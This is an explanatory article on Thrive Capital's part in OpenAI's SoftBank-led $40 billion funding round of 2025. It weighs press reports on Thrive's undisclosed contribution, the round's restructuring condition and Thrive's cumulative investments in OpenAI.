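# Thrive Capital's part in OpenAI's $40 billion funding round of 2025

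## The 2025 round and Thrive's place in it

Thrive Capital, a New York venture capital firm, was one of several co-investors in the funding round that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced on March 31, 2025. SoftBank Group, a Japanese technology investor, led the round. It promised OpenAI up to $40 billion and planned to pass up to $10 billion of that commitment to other investors, including Thrive. Thrive, OpenAI and SoftBank have not disclosed how much Thrive invested, and the reporters who learned what some other investors paid did not give a figure for Thrive.

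### OpenAI's capped-profit structure

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated aim of building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that handles tasks at least as well as people do, and making it benefit everyone. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit controlled the company, and a rule known as capped profit limited how much any investor could earn from it. Under a hypothetical cap of ten times, an investor who put in $100 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

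A cap on returns is awkward for a venture capital firm. Such firms expect many of their investments to disappoint and rely on a few enormous successes to make up for them, and a cap limits only those successes. The Information, a technology news site, reported while the restructuring was still awaiting approval that the rule limited what early backers such as Microsoft and Khosla Ventures could earn, and that newer investors, including Thrive and SoftBank, could expect no major gains unless OpenAI restructured. Control of OpenAI was also in question. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days, as Mathews (2024) recalled in *IT’S OFFICIAL* for Fortune.

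OpenAI's remedy was a recapitalization that would replace capped profit rights with ordinary shares. It had not finished this by March 2025, so it could not yet sell investors the shares they wanted. Instead, they received convertible interest rights, which would turn into preferred shares once the recapitalization was done. Most of the $40 billion was not due until the end of the year, and the amount depended on whether OpenAI had restructured by then.

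### Thrive Capital

Joshua Kushner founded Thrive in 2011, when he was 26 (Fortune, 2024), and is still its chief executive. He is the son of the real estate developer Charles Kushner and the brother of Jared Kushner, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Fortune's *Josh Kushner* lists Instagram, Twitch and the eyewear seller Warby Parker among the firm's early successes, and GitHub and the payments company Stripe among its other holdings. *SCOOP* (Newcomer, 2026) adds the data company Databricks, the coding tool Cursor and the weapons maker Anduril.

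Thrive makes a small number of large investments. About 90 percent of the capital in each fund goes into its 15 biggest investments, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited in InternetUA's *Засновник Thrive Capital застеріг венчурних інвесторів від ейфорії навколо ШІ* (2026). Kushner put the firm's assets under management at $60 billion in his first formal letter to investors, in August 2026, but The Next Web's *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter* (2026), an article about the same letter, gave roughly $25 billion. Kushner's own figure deserves more weight, though neither figure describes the firm in March 2025.

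By then, Thrive had invested in OpenAI repeatedly. Kushner was close enough to Altman that Clark and Mascarenhas's *Why Josh Kushner Became OpenAI’s Fundraising Sherpa* presents him as the company's guide to raising money from other investors.

### The terms, and how SoftBank shared them out

OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) put the deal at $40 billion and the company's post-money valuation, which includes the new cash, at $300 billion. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gave a consistent pre-money valuation, which excludes the cash, of $260 billion. At that price, and with the full $40 billion paid, $1 billion bought a claim on about a third of one percent of OpenAI. SoftBank's $30 billion bought about 10 percent, and the $10 billion set aside for co-investors bought a little over 3 percent in total.

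In a deal of this kind, the lead investor negotiates the price and terms with the company and commits to the whole amount. It then offers parts of that commitment to other investors, who together form the syndicate, and its own share falls by whatever they take. The company gets a large commitment from a single investor, the lead avoids carrying all the risk, and the co-investors do far less work but normally invest at a price somebody else has negotiated.

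SoftBank said that it and OpenAI had both opened talks with large institutional investors about joining the round. OpenAI therefore helped decide who could invest, which is relevant to whether an earlier backer such as Thrive had an advantage.

Investors paid the money at two closings. Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*, reported for Bloomberg that SoftBank would start with $7.5 billion and the syndicate with $2.5 billion, followed by $22.5 billion from SoftBank and $7.5 billion from the syndicate by the end of 2025. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) put the syndicate's final total at $11.0 billion, $1 billion more than planned, and the whole round at $41.0 billion.

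### From leader to co-investor

Six months earlier the roles had been the other way round. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation, with Thrive in the lead and SoftBank among the participants. Thrive put in $1.3 billion according to Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in funds at $157-billion valuation* (2024), a Bloomberg story, which would be about a fifth of that round. (Another report put the sum higher.)

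The change came about because the sums had grown too large for Thrive, not because Thrive had lost interest or standing. SoftBank's share of the 2025 round, up to $30 billion, was three times the size of Thrive's largest fund, a $10 billion fund announced only in February 2026. SoftBank planned to borrow from Mizuho Bank and other lenders to make its first payment. In Reuters' *OpenAI to raise $40 billion in SoftBank-led round to boost AI efforts*, D.A. Davidson analyst Gil Luria said SoftBank might be almost the only investor willing to back OpenAI's plans on this scale, and he doubted that even SoftBank had the capital.

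Thrive did not lead the round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, though later descriptions can give that impression. Fortune's profile of Kushner, for example, correctly says that Thrive led funding rounds for OpenAI and that OpenAI is "now valued at $300 billion", but it puts both facts in one sentence.

### The evidence that Thrive took part

In October 2024, OpenAI did not name its investors, but Thrive confirmed to Mathews by email that it had invested in and led the round. There is no similar public statement about the 2025 round. OpenAI's announcement mentioned only SoftBank. SoftBank referred to "co-investors" in March and "third-party co-investors" in December, but did not name any of them.

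An anonymous person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the rest of the money would come from Microsoft, Coatue Management, Altimeter Capital and Thrive. (Coatue and Altimeter are investment firms that already owned part of OpenAI.) Ghaffary's Bloomberg report named the same four, also citing an anonymous person familiar with the agreement. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $40B in funding, increasing its post-money valuation to $300B* (2025) listed them without attribution, so it adds little evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether Reuters and Bloomberg spoke to the same person, so their matching lists may amount to one source. Nobody had paid anything on the day of the announcement, and the lists named investors who were expected to pay.

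Sri Muppidi reported in a column in The Information that the financing included checks from Thrive, Altimeter and Coatue. Muppidi wrote it when OpenAI had "just raised $10 billion", the amount of the first closing, and it describes money paid, or at least committed for that closing. Thrive and Microsoft were both named in March, but the column includes Thrive and not Microsoft. It may not have been meant as a full list, so the omission doesn't prove that Microsoft stayed out, but it does show why the March names needed checking.

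On August 1, 2025, *OpenAI's latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed* (Smith, 2025) relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI had raised another $8.3 billion at the same $300 billion valuation. Dragoneer Investment Group supplied $2.8 billion. Thrive was again among the investors, along with other earlier backers and new ones such as Blackstone, TPG and T. Rowe Price.

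The "fresh round led by Dragoneer" that Smith described was almost certainly the rest of the syndicate's share of the SoftBank round, not a separate deal. Entrepreneur India's *OpenAI Raises USD 8.3 Bn at USD 300 Bn Valuation*, which also drew on the Times, reported that OpenAI had expected a further $7.5 billion by the end of the year and had filled that part early because demand was so strong. Two weeks later, Clark's (2025) Bloomberg report, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, also treated the $8.3 billion as part of the $40 billion round, which was still open. The $2.5 billion from the spring and the $8.3 billion from August add up to $10.8 billion, close to the $11.0 billion that SoftBank later reported for all co-investors.

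Thrive most likely paid into the round twice, once around April and again in August. This is an inference from two reports, each based on unnamed sources. The evidence that Thrive took part at all is stronger, because several newsrooms reported it at different stages of the deal and none of the parties is known to have disputed it.

### What the missing amount could be

The known figures allow only a rough estimate of Thrive's share. Excluding Dragoneer's $2.8 billion, the August money comes to $5.5 billion, which the reports attribute to a dozen other named firms. An equal split would give each about $460 million, but investors in such rounds do not take equal parts, and Dragoneer alone took a third of the August money. Even less is known about the spring payment. Ghaffary reported that the hedge fund Magnetar Capital was in talks and might contribute up to $1 billion to the round, but gave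 no amount for Thrive.

Two other deals from the same period could be confused with Thrive's investment in the SoftBank round. Chernova, in *Sources*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that Thrive had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2025 at a valuation of $285 billion, in a transaction akin to a call option, which is a right to buy later at a price fixed now. This was a separate purchase, so the $1 billion is not the missing figure for Thrive's contribution to the round. The $285 billion valuation matches neither the pre-money nor the post-money valuation of the round, and by the time of Chernova's report OpenAI was seeking money at $830 billion. The sale of about $6 billion of employees' shares that Clark described in August 2025, with Thrive among the planned buyers, was also separate. It valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and the proceeds were to go to current and former staff, not to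 OpenAI.

A stock market listing may eventually bring better information, though perhaps not about Thrive. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that OpenAI had confidentially submitted its S-1, the registration document for a listing in the United States. Even a public S-1 has to identify only those outside shareholders who own more than 5 percent, and it does not have to show how much they bought in each round.

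### The Information's correction

The Information initially misreported Thrive's terms in the SoftBank round, an error that bears directly on whether OpenAI favored the firm. When Thrive led the October 2024 round, it obtained an option to invest another $1 billion at a $150 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI closes record $6.6B funding round at $157B valuation* (2024). No other investor is known to have had such an option. The first version of Muppidi's column in The Information said that Thrive had used the option in the SoftBank round and bought at the earlier price. The column was later corrected, based on information from a person close to the fundraise, to say that Thrive still held the option and was investing on the same terms as everyone else.

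The two versions differ by a good deal of money. SoftBank and the others paid a price based on a $260 billion valuation. If Thrive had invested $1 billion at the October price, its stake would have been worth about $1.7 billion at the price its fellow investors were paying that same month, an immediate paper gain of about $700 million, assuming OpenAI issued few new shares in between. This gain would have come at the expense of OpenAI's other owners, because Thrive would have received a larger stake for the same cash. The discount would have come from a 2024 contract, but it would still have been a privilege in the 2025 round.

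According to the corrected report, Thrive received no discount. The correction is based on one unnamed source, and people close to a deal have reason to play down special treatment, especially when the lead investor is paying full price. Still, news outlets don't lightly retract the main point of their own stories, and no later report has revived the original claim. It is therefore sensible to accept the correction and stop citing the discount as fact.

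Equal terms did not determine how much each investor could buy. By August, investors were asking for five times what was on offer, according to the Times report that Smith relayed, and to make room for new backers, OpenAI gave many early ones smaller allocations than they wanted. Smith did not name those firms, so it is unclear whether Thrive was among them or received special treatment after its long support. Because Thrive had paid the full price in the spring, it still held its right to buy another $1 billion at the old price.

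## How the payments depended on OpenAI's restructuring

Thrive paid the same price as SoftBank and the other co-investors, but in April 2025 none of them could know what form their investment would eventually take. That depended on a reorganization that OpenAI had not yet carried out and that, The Information reported, needed approval from Microsoft and two state attorneys general. SoftBank dealt with the uncertainty by splitting its commitment into two payments and making $20 billion of the second conditional on the reorganization.

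### The two closings

The first $10 billion did not depend on the restructuring. OpenAI received it on April 15, 2025, according to SoftBank Group's *Consolidated Financial Report For the Fiscal Year Ended March 31, 2025* (2025). Co-investors supplied $1.5 billion that day. SoftBank borrowed the other $8.5 billion and invested it through Vision Fund 2, the fund that holds its OpenAI stake. The split eventually matched the one Ghaffary had reported two weeks before the payment, $7.5 billion from SoftBank and $2.5 billion from the syndicate.

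Vision Fund 2 then had 90 days to transfer up to $1 billion more to co-investors. By May 9, co-investors had taken $1.84 billion in all, which left SoftBank with $8.16 billion. In its annual report, SoftBank Group (2025) counted its own investment as $7.5 billion, so co-investors must have taken the whole extra $1 billion. Anyone who joined after April 15 took over rights that SoftBank had already bought, and OpenAI's $10 billion stayed the same. Thrive could have joined on April 15 or in the following weeks, but SoftBank has not named the firms in either group.

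SoftBank planned the second closing for December 2025. It would pay up to $30 billion, including the syndicate's part, if OpenAI met the "Funding Conditions" in the release by the end of the year. OpenAI would have until early 2026 in "certain circumstances", which SoftBank did not explain. If OpenAI missed the deadline, the payment would be $10 billion.

### What OpenAI had to do

Under the condition published in SoftBank's release, OpenAI Global, the for-profit subsidiary of the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc., had to complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall". In finance, a waterfall is the order in which a company pays those with claims on its money. One group collects up to a set amount, then the next group collects, and so on.

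Under OpenAI's capped-profit arrangement, investors' returns were limited and the nonprofit was paid last. Recapitalizing the company meant instead giving each owner a fraction of the whole company, however valuable it became.

News reports often shortened the condition to OpenAI "becoming for-profit". NBC DFW, a Texas television station, told readers that SoftBank could pay less if OpenAI did not "restructure into a for-profit entity" by December 31. But OpenAI Global already was a for-profit entity. OpenAI (2025) objected to similar language in a court filing that April, where it called the claim that it planned to "convert" from a nonprofit false, because the nonprofit would go on existing. (OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk at the time and had an obvious interest in that description.)

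The shorthand also confuses profits with control. SoftBank's published wording concerns how OpenAI distributes its profits and does not require the nonprofit to give up control. According to Ghaffary's unnamed source, OpenAI did intend at that point to make the business independent of the nonprofit. Anyone who mistook that plan for SoftBank's condition would have expected SoftBank to object when OpenAI dropped the plan in May. However, SoftBank published only a summary of the terms, and the contract may define the recapitalization more precisely.

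### What a co-investor held

Investors at first held convertible interest rights, which were claims on OpenAI Global. These rights would convert into preferred shares in a new company, and the preferred shares would convert into common stock if that company went public.

The preferred shares carry a 1x liquidation preference, which means that if the company is sold or winds up, their holders can take back the amount they invested before common shareholders receive anything. Holders of convertible preferred shares can normally take a common shareholder's proportional share of the proceeds instead, if that is larger, so the preference affects what they receive only when the proceeds are low. It disappears in a stock market listing, because the shares then convert into common stock automatically.

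A hypothetical co-investor who put in $100 million in April 2025, at a post-money valuation of $300 billion, would have bought about 0.033 percent of OpenAI. The $100 million is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, not an estimate of Thrive's investment.

Before conversion, an investor in the round has a contractual claim but no shares. The capped-profit rule still applies, and the liquidation preference belongs to preferred shares that do not exist yet. SoftBank did not disclose what a holder would receive if OpenAI were sold before the conversion or never restructured.

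After conversion, the investor owns preferred shares equal to about 0.033 percent of the new company, as long as OpenAI issues no more shares. If the company is worth $600 billion, the stake is worth $200 million, and its value has no cap.

If a buyer paid only $60 billion for OpenAI, the investor's proportional share would be $20 million. The investor would therefore rely on the preference and get back the full $100 million, provided the price covered everyone with the same right. If preferred shareholders were owed a total of $80 billion and ranked equally, each would receive 75% of what they were owed. The investor would get $75 million, and common shareholders would get nothing. How the 2025 shares rank against those from other rounds is not public.

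Leaving later share issues aside, the preference helps investors only if OpenAI is sold for less than $300 billion. By February 2026 its valuation was well above that. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives a pre-money valuation of $730 billion for OpenAI's next round, at which the hypothetical stake would be worth up to $243 million. SoftBank agreed to buy another $30 billion of preferred shares in that round. Preferred shares usually carry their own preference, so if OpenAI's value collapsed, the 2025 investors would probably have to share the proceeds with more claimants or be paid after them.

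### If OpenAI had missed the deadline

SoftBank's gross commitment, the total it had promised OpenAI before passing any of it on, would have fallen from $40 billion to $20 billion. OpenAI had received $10 billion of that in April and would have received the rest at the second closing.

Ghaffary, however, reported for Bloomberg that SoftBank could cut its contribution "to $20 billion from $30 billion". These figures are not directly comparable, because the $30 billion is SoftBank's $40 billion commitment minus the $10 billion it meant to syndicate to co-investors, while the $20 billion is the amount before any syndication.

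An unusual clause in the terms probably explains the mixture. If OpenAI missed the deadline, SoftBank would owe its full $10 billion at the second closing, however much its co-investors contributed. Only the co-investors' money from the first closing would still reduce SoftBank's total. They took $2.5 billion of that closing, so SoftBank's net investment would have been $17.5 billion. On a consistent basis, its commitment would have dropped from $40 billion to $20 billion gross, or from $30 billion to $17.5 billion net.

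| | First closing | Later payments | Total | SoftBank's own money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, condition met | $10 billion | up to $30 billion | up to $40 billion | up to $30 billion |
| Condition missed | $10 billion | $10 billion, plus anything from co-investors | $20 billion, plus anything from co-investors | $17.5 billion |
| What happened | $10 billion | $31 billion | $41 billion | $30 billion |

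Accounts also differ on whether the cut was automatic. Ghaffary's source described it as optional for SoftBank. SoftBank's release simply gives $10 billion as the amount due. Yoshimitsu Goto, SoftBank's finance chief, used both "can be reduced" and "will be reduced" in a presentation to investors and reporters, according to the English transcript, SoftBank Group's *SFTBY Q4 2024 Earnings Call* (2025).

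None of this shows whether a co-investor such as Thrive had the same protection as SoftBank, a weaker version or none. The syndication clause allows co-investors to pay at the second closing even if the restructuring fails, and Ghaffary's source said that OpenAI could seek other investors to make up the sum. But SoftBank did not disclose whether firms that had committed money for that closing could withdraw, or whether those that paid in April could ask for a refund.

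If the $8.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly raised in August was the syndicate's part of the second payment, as seems likely from the amounts, co-investors had committed it, and may have paid it, almost three months before OpenAI restructured. SoftBank, the lead investor, held back its $22.5 billion until December. Thrive could therefore have carried more of the restructuring risk than SoftBank, relative to what each invested.

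### From the May decision to the last payment

On May 5, five weeks after signing the deal, OpenAI (2025) announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* that the nonprofit would keep control of the for-profit company, which the earlier plan would have made independent. The company would become a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter also binds it to a stated public purpose. OpenAI would still replace the capped-profit system with what Altman called "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", the part of the plan that mattered for SoftBank's condition.

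Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025), citing The Information, reports that he also said SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion. Altman needed the money, so his statement alone would not establish SoftBank's view.

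Goto answered for SoftBank on May 13, when a reporter asked whether the investment would suffer now that OpenAI had given up on becoming a for-profit organization. Goto called that a misunderstanding. He said SoftBank was investing in the business underneath the nonprofit, and that the new direction was neither wrong nor unexpected. He also said the event that would reduce the commitment had not occurred. NBC DFW treated his remarks as SoftBank's first public approval of the plan.

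The plan had been accepted, but the condition would be met only once OpenAI completed the recapitalization. Goto repeated that OpenAI had until the end of the year. He warned that other parties might intervene and said SoftBank could only wait and see. NBC DFW cited a Financial Times report that Microsoft was the main obstacle at the time.

The Information reported, citing one person with knowledge of the decision, that SoftBank's board later approved the remaining $22.5 billion on the condition that OpenAI finish a restructuring that would allow an eventual public offering. By then the new plan, which kept the nonprofit in control, had been public for months, so the approval is better evidence that SoftBank would consider the plan sufficient than the May remarks were.

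OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025. Vision Fund 2 and the other investors became shareholders of a new Delaware company, OpenAI Group PBC, according to SoftBank Group (2026). Microsoft, which had dropped its resistance, received 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received shares worth about $130 billion, or roughly 26 percent of the company if Microsoft's stake is valued at the same price per share. The new arrangement replaced the old waterfall. All stockholders now gain in proportion to their holdings when the company's value rises, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains.

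SoftBank paid the $22.5 billion on December 26, five days before the deadline, completing its own $30 billion and the $41.0 billion round. It described the co-investors' $11.0 billion as "oversubscribed and upsized". By paying in full, SoftBank showed that it accepted a recapitalization under nonprofit control as meeting the condition, which had been in question since May.

### Whether the deadline put pressure on the nonprofit

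Ghaffary noted the day after the signing that the terms gave OpenAI "an incentive to complete the process of restructuring quickly". That incentive is open to objection. The nonprofit was entitled to all profits above the investors' caps, and its directors had to decide what it should receive for giving up that right. They also controlled the company that stood to lose $20 billion of SoftBank's commitment if the talks dragged on. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to protect the charity's interests, faced the same deadline, which investors had chosen, and a long review could have cost OpenAI a great deal of money.

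OpenAI maintains that the review was neither rushed nor a formality. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the recapitalization followed nearly a year of dialogue with the two attorneys general and that OpenAI made several changes as a result. In May, the company had promised that independent financial advisers would support the size of the stake given to the nonprofit. Taylor did not discuss SoftBank's deadline.

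The events suggest that OpenAI kept control of its restructuring despite the funding deadline. The deadline was already in force when OpenAI abandoned its plan for an independent business after talking to the attorneys general. SoftBank did not publicly threaten to leave, and Goto told reporters that $20 billion would still be a large investment and that the smaller sum would not change the relationship. The deadline also gave the attorneys general and Microsoft a reason to hold out for concessions, because OpenAI needed their consent by a certain date.

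It is harder to judge whether the nonprofit was paid enough. It exchanged an open-ended claim on profits above the caps for about a quarter of the shares, plus a right to more if the company reaches a certain valuation. Whether it would have obtained a larger share without a deadline depends on the offers the parties made and rejected, none of which Taylor disclosed. The objection that the deadline reduced the nonprofit's compensation is therefore plausible but unproven. The nonprofit kept control, so the objection that the deadline took it away is wrong.

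Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked a federal court to unwind the conversion (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, 2026). On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The new share structure therefore stood without a ruling on the merits. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

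## Adding up what Thrive has invested since 2023

The 2025 round accounts for only part of Thrive's stake in OpenAI. Thrive has bought into the company at least six times and was a planned buyer a seventh time. News reports give amounts for three of these purchases, which total between $2.3 billion and $2.4 billion. That total is a minimum and excludes the 2025 round.

The Financial Times's *Thrive Capital* (2024) puts Thrive's 2023 investment at $130 million. Bloomberg reported $1.3 billion for the October 2024 round. CNBC's *Thrive Capital invested about $1 billion in OpenAI* (2026) describes a purchase in December 2025, citing one unnamed source. For the other deals, the evidence shows only that Thrive took part or planned to. Beltran (2023), in *How Joshua Kushner created a VC powerhouse with Thrive Capital*, covers a sale of employees' shares in 2023, and OpenAI (2026) named Thrive among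 the investors in its $122 billion round of March 2026.

| When | Valuation | Thrive's amount | What Thrive bought | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 or early 2023 | $29 billion | about $130 million | First stake, possibly existing shares | Financial Times and Beltran agree on the amount |
| From October 2023 | $86 billion | undisclosed | Employees' shares, in a tender offer that Thrive led | Financial Times and Beltran agree on Thrive's role |
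| October 2024 | $157 billion | about $1.3 billion | New investment, in a round that Thrive led | Thrive confirmed its role; the amount comes from press reports |
| 2025, probably April and August | $300 billion | undisclosed | Part of the SoftBank round | Several reports, all from unnamed sources |
| Second half of 2025 | $500 billion | undisclosed | Employees' shares; Thrive was a planned buyer | Bloomberg report from before the sale |
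| December 2025 | $285 billion | about $1 billion | Separate purchase, akin to a call option | Wall Street Journal and CNBC, the latter from one unnamed source |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | undisclosed | New investment | OpenAI named Thrive |

### The first purchases

Accounts of Thrive's first investment differ slightly on the date, the price and the size. The Next Web dates it to 2022, while Beltran, writing in December 2023, placed it "earlier this year". According to a 2023 cover story in Fortune, Kushner was the first venture capitalist Altman called when ChatGPT was close to its launch in late 2022. The two dates could both be right, since the men may have started talking that year and settled the deal in the next. *The New World* (Stern, 2025), a long profile based on interviews with Kushner, gives the amount as $150 million.

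It is less clear who received the money. Fortune has described the deal as a funding round that Thrive led, but The Information reported that Thrive and other investors bought employees' shares around April 2023 at a $27 billion valuation. The dates and prices are so close that both outlets are probably describing the same deal. In that case, the $130 million went to OpenAI's staff, not to the company. If there were two deals, Thrive's total is higher by an unknown amount.

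For its next purchase, Thrive led a tender offer in October 2023, an organized purchase of existing shares that let OpenAI employees sell some of their holdings. The Information reported a valuation of at least $80 billion, about three times the valuation in April. The sale was still under way when the board fired Altman that November, and it eventually valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

Employees kept the cash from this tender, although Beltran calls it "another round of financing". This hardly matters to Thrive, since shares bought from employees gain value like any others. But an estimate of how much of OpenAI's spending Thrive has paid for has to leave out the 2023 tender, anything Thrive bought from staff in 2025 and perhaps the first $130 million.

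Thrive's part of the tender is hard to estimate. In *How Investors Are Using SPVs to Buy Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, Mascarenhas puts one Thrive-led purchase of existing OpenAI shares at hundreds of millions of dollars. That purchase could be either of the 2023 deals, and the figure covers all the buyers, not just Thrive.

### Two meanings of $1.3 billion

Bloomberg reported that Thrive put $1.3 billion into the October 2024 round alone. The next month, Royle (2024), in *Joshua Kushner*, gave $1.3 billion as Thrive's total investment in OpenAI to date. Thrive's total at the end of 2024 was therefore either $1.43 billion, if Bloomberg's figure is added to the earlier $130 million, or Royle's $1.3 billion. Adding the $1 billion from December 2025 gives the range of $2.3 billion to $2.4 billion.

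A third figure may explain the mismatch. BTW Media's *Thrive Capital secures exclusive clause in OpenAI's funding*, written while investors were still assembling the round, put Thrive's contribution at $1.2 billion. Adding the $130 million from 2023 gives $1.33 billion, which rounds to Royle's total. Bloomberg's figure for the round would then be slightly too high.

Even so, Royle's figure can't be a complete total. The Financial Times reported in the same month that Thrive had also bought an undisclosed amount of stock from employees, but $1.2 billion plus $130 million already accounts for Royle's whole figure.

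The Verge's *OpenAI just raised $6.6 billion to build ever-larger AI models* (2024) cited a lower Financial Times figure of $1 billion for Thrive's investment in that round, which would reduce the overall minimum to about $2.1 billion. The Financial Times later wrote "over $1bn", so the lower figure was probably rounded.

The Next Web's article on Thrive's 2026 investor letter says that Thrive committed "around a billion dollars more" across the rounds that valued OpenAI at $150 billion and $285 billion. Taken literally, this means one billion for both purchases combined, but other reports give about a billion or more for each. Relying on the article's figure would therefore understate the total by more than $1 billion.

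### Outside money in Thrive's investments

Some of the money counted as Thrive's came from outside its main funds. A special purpose vehicle, or SPV, is a pool of money that an investment firm raises to buy a stake in a single company. The firm chooses the deal and manages the stake, while the vehicle's investors carry the risk of loss and normally keep most of the profit.

The Financial Times reported that more than half of Thrive's investment in the October 2024 round came from its own funds and the rest from partners. It named the California Public Employees' Retirement System, a large pension fund, as a partner in Thrive's vehicles. BTW Media also said the $1.2 billion came from both Thrive's funds and a vehicle for smaller investors.

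One clue to the split is a September 2024 headline from The Information, "Thrive Capital Raises $391.3 Million, Possibly For OpenAI Deal", which Thrive Capital (2025) lists among its press coverage. If the money was for that deal, it supplied about a third of the $1.2 billion, and Thrive's funds supplied the other $800 million or so. That would be consistent with "more than half", but the headline gives the OpenAI deal only as a possible purpose.

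Mascarenhas reports that Thrive had earlier set up a smaller SPV, of less than $10 million, alongside its purchase of existing OpenAI shares, to give its fund investors some extra exposure. At the time of the $86 billion tender, Clark wrote in *The SPVs Behind Venture Capital’s Biggest Bets* that SPVs had helped pay for Thrive's investment in Stripe and lowered the risk to its core fund, and that Thrive could do the same with OpenAI.

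Thrive has therefore directed at least $2.3 billion to $2.4 billion into OpenAI shares. The amount its own funds have at risk could be several hundred million dollars less.

### The 2024 option and the December 2025 purchase

The October 2024 round gave Thrive an option to invest up to another $1 billion at the same valuation until the end of 2025. The Verge and BTW Media reported that OpenAI did not offer the option to other investors. Some reports give the valuation as $150 billion, which excludes the $6.6 billion raised in the round, and others as $157 billion, which includes it.

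The option let Thrive wait to see whether OpenAI's value rose during 2025 before deciding whether to buy at the old price, and Thrive would have lost nothing by letting it lapse if the value fell. OpenAI's valuation reached $300 billion in the spring. According to The Information's corrected account, Thrive still held the option then. The employee share sale planned that August valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

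In December, the option's last month, Thrive invested about $1 billion at a $285 billion valuation. In the Wall Street Journal, Chernova compared the transaction to a call option, and CNBC called it a "preferential deal". Thrive may have used the 2024 option on changed terms, or a separate right.

The amount and the month suggest that Thrive was exercising its old option, but the price suggests otherwise. $1 billion bought 0.64 percent of OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion, and 0.35 percent at $285 billion. If Thrive was exercising that option, it accepted little more than half the stake it had been entitled to.

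New shares could explain some of that gap. An option usually fixes a price per share, so the matching company valuation rises as the company issues more shares. If investors' claims are treated as shares, the SoftBank round, which added $40 billion to a $260 billion valuation, increased OpenAI's share count by about 15 percent. The October 2024 price would then have matched a valuation of about $181 billion. For that valuation to reach $285 billion, the share count would have had to grow another 57 percent. The recapitalization may have changed the count again, but a claim that it grew that much would need evidence.

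OpenAI may instead have given Thrive a new right earlier in 2025, when $285 billion was close to the going price, and Thrive may have used it in December. That would fit both Chernova's comparison and the large discount, but it wouldn't explain what happened to the 2024 option. If Thrive used that option as well, the total is missing up to $1 billion more. The reports don't show which happened, so the $1 billion isn't proof that Thrive exercised its 2024 option.

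OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on February 27, gave a pre-money valuation of $730 billion for the next round. That is 2.56 times $285 billion, so Thrive's $1 billion had become about $2.6 billion on paper within three months.

This figure does not account for dilution, the shrinking of a stake when a company issues new shares. In the same month as Thrive's purchase, SoftBank made its final payment of $22.5 billion, which bought 7.5 percent of OpenAI at the round's price. If the $285 billion valuation did not yet count those shares, the multiple falls to about 2.4. Much of the gain existed at the time of purchase, because Thrive bought at a valuation 43 percent below the $500 billion set for the employee sale in August.

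### The cap table of April 2026

A higher total for Thrive, $3.5 billion, began to circulate in early April 2026, when the investor Sheel Mohnot posted on X a cap table of OpenAI, which lists the company's owners and their shares. The table showed Thrive with a 1.98 percent stake worth $16.9 billion, according to MEXC's *OpenAI's Cap Table Is Out* (2026), an article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange. The article calls the table "leaked" but adds that it appears to be reconstructed from public filings and data on trades in existing shares, which would make it an outsider's estimate rather than a company record.

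The figures in Thrive's row are consistent with each other. OpenAI's post-money valuation in the March round was $852 billion, and 1.98 percent of that is $16.9 billion, or 4.8 times the $3.5 billion invested. But this confirms only the arithmetic, and other parts of the article are less consistent. The article puts SoftBank's gain at more than $50 billion, but its figure for SoftBank's stake, $99.3 billion, is only $34.7 billion more than its figure for SoftBank's commitment, $64.6 billion.

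Microsoft's row has a more serious problem, which may affect Thrive's too. The table lists Microsoft's stake as 26.79 percent, almost exactly what it held after the recapitalization in October 2025. OpenAI had since raised $122 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, which reduces every existing holding by about 14 percent. Microsoft's stake should have dropped from 27 percent to about 23 percent unless it bought more shares. Microsoft did take part in the March round, but staying near 27 percent would have cost about $33 billion, and the table lists only $13 billion in Microsoft investment since 2019.

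The compiler seems to have multiplied a percentage from before the round by a valuation from after it. OpenAI described the $122 billion as committed capital, so some of the new shares may not have been issued yet, but in that case the percentage shouldn't be multiplied by $852 billion. If Thrive's 1.98 percent also dates from before the round, its older holdings came to about 1.7 percent afterward, worth $14.5 billion, plus whatever it bought in March.

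Subtracting the known purchases from $3.5 billion leaves $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion. Thrive's contribution to the SoftBank round can't be isolated from this remainder, which also includes its spending in the tender at an $86 billion valuation, on any employees' shares bought at a $500 billion valuation, in the March 2026 round, and possibly on the 2024 option.

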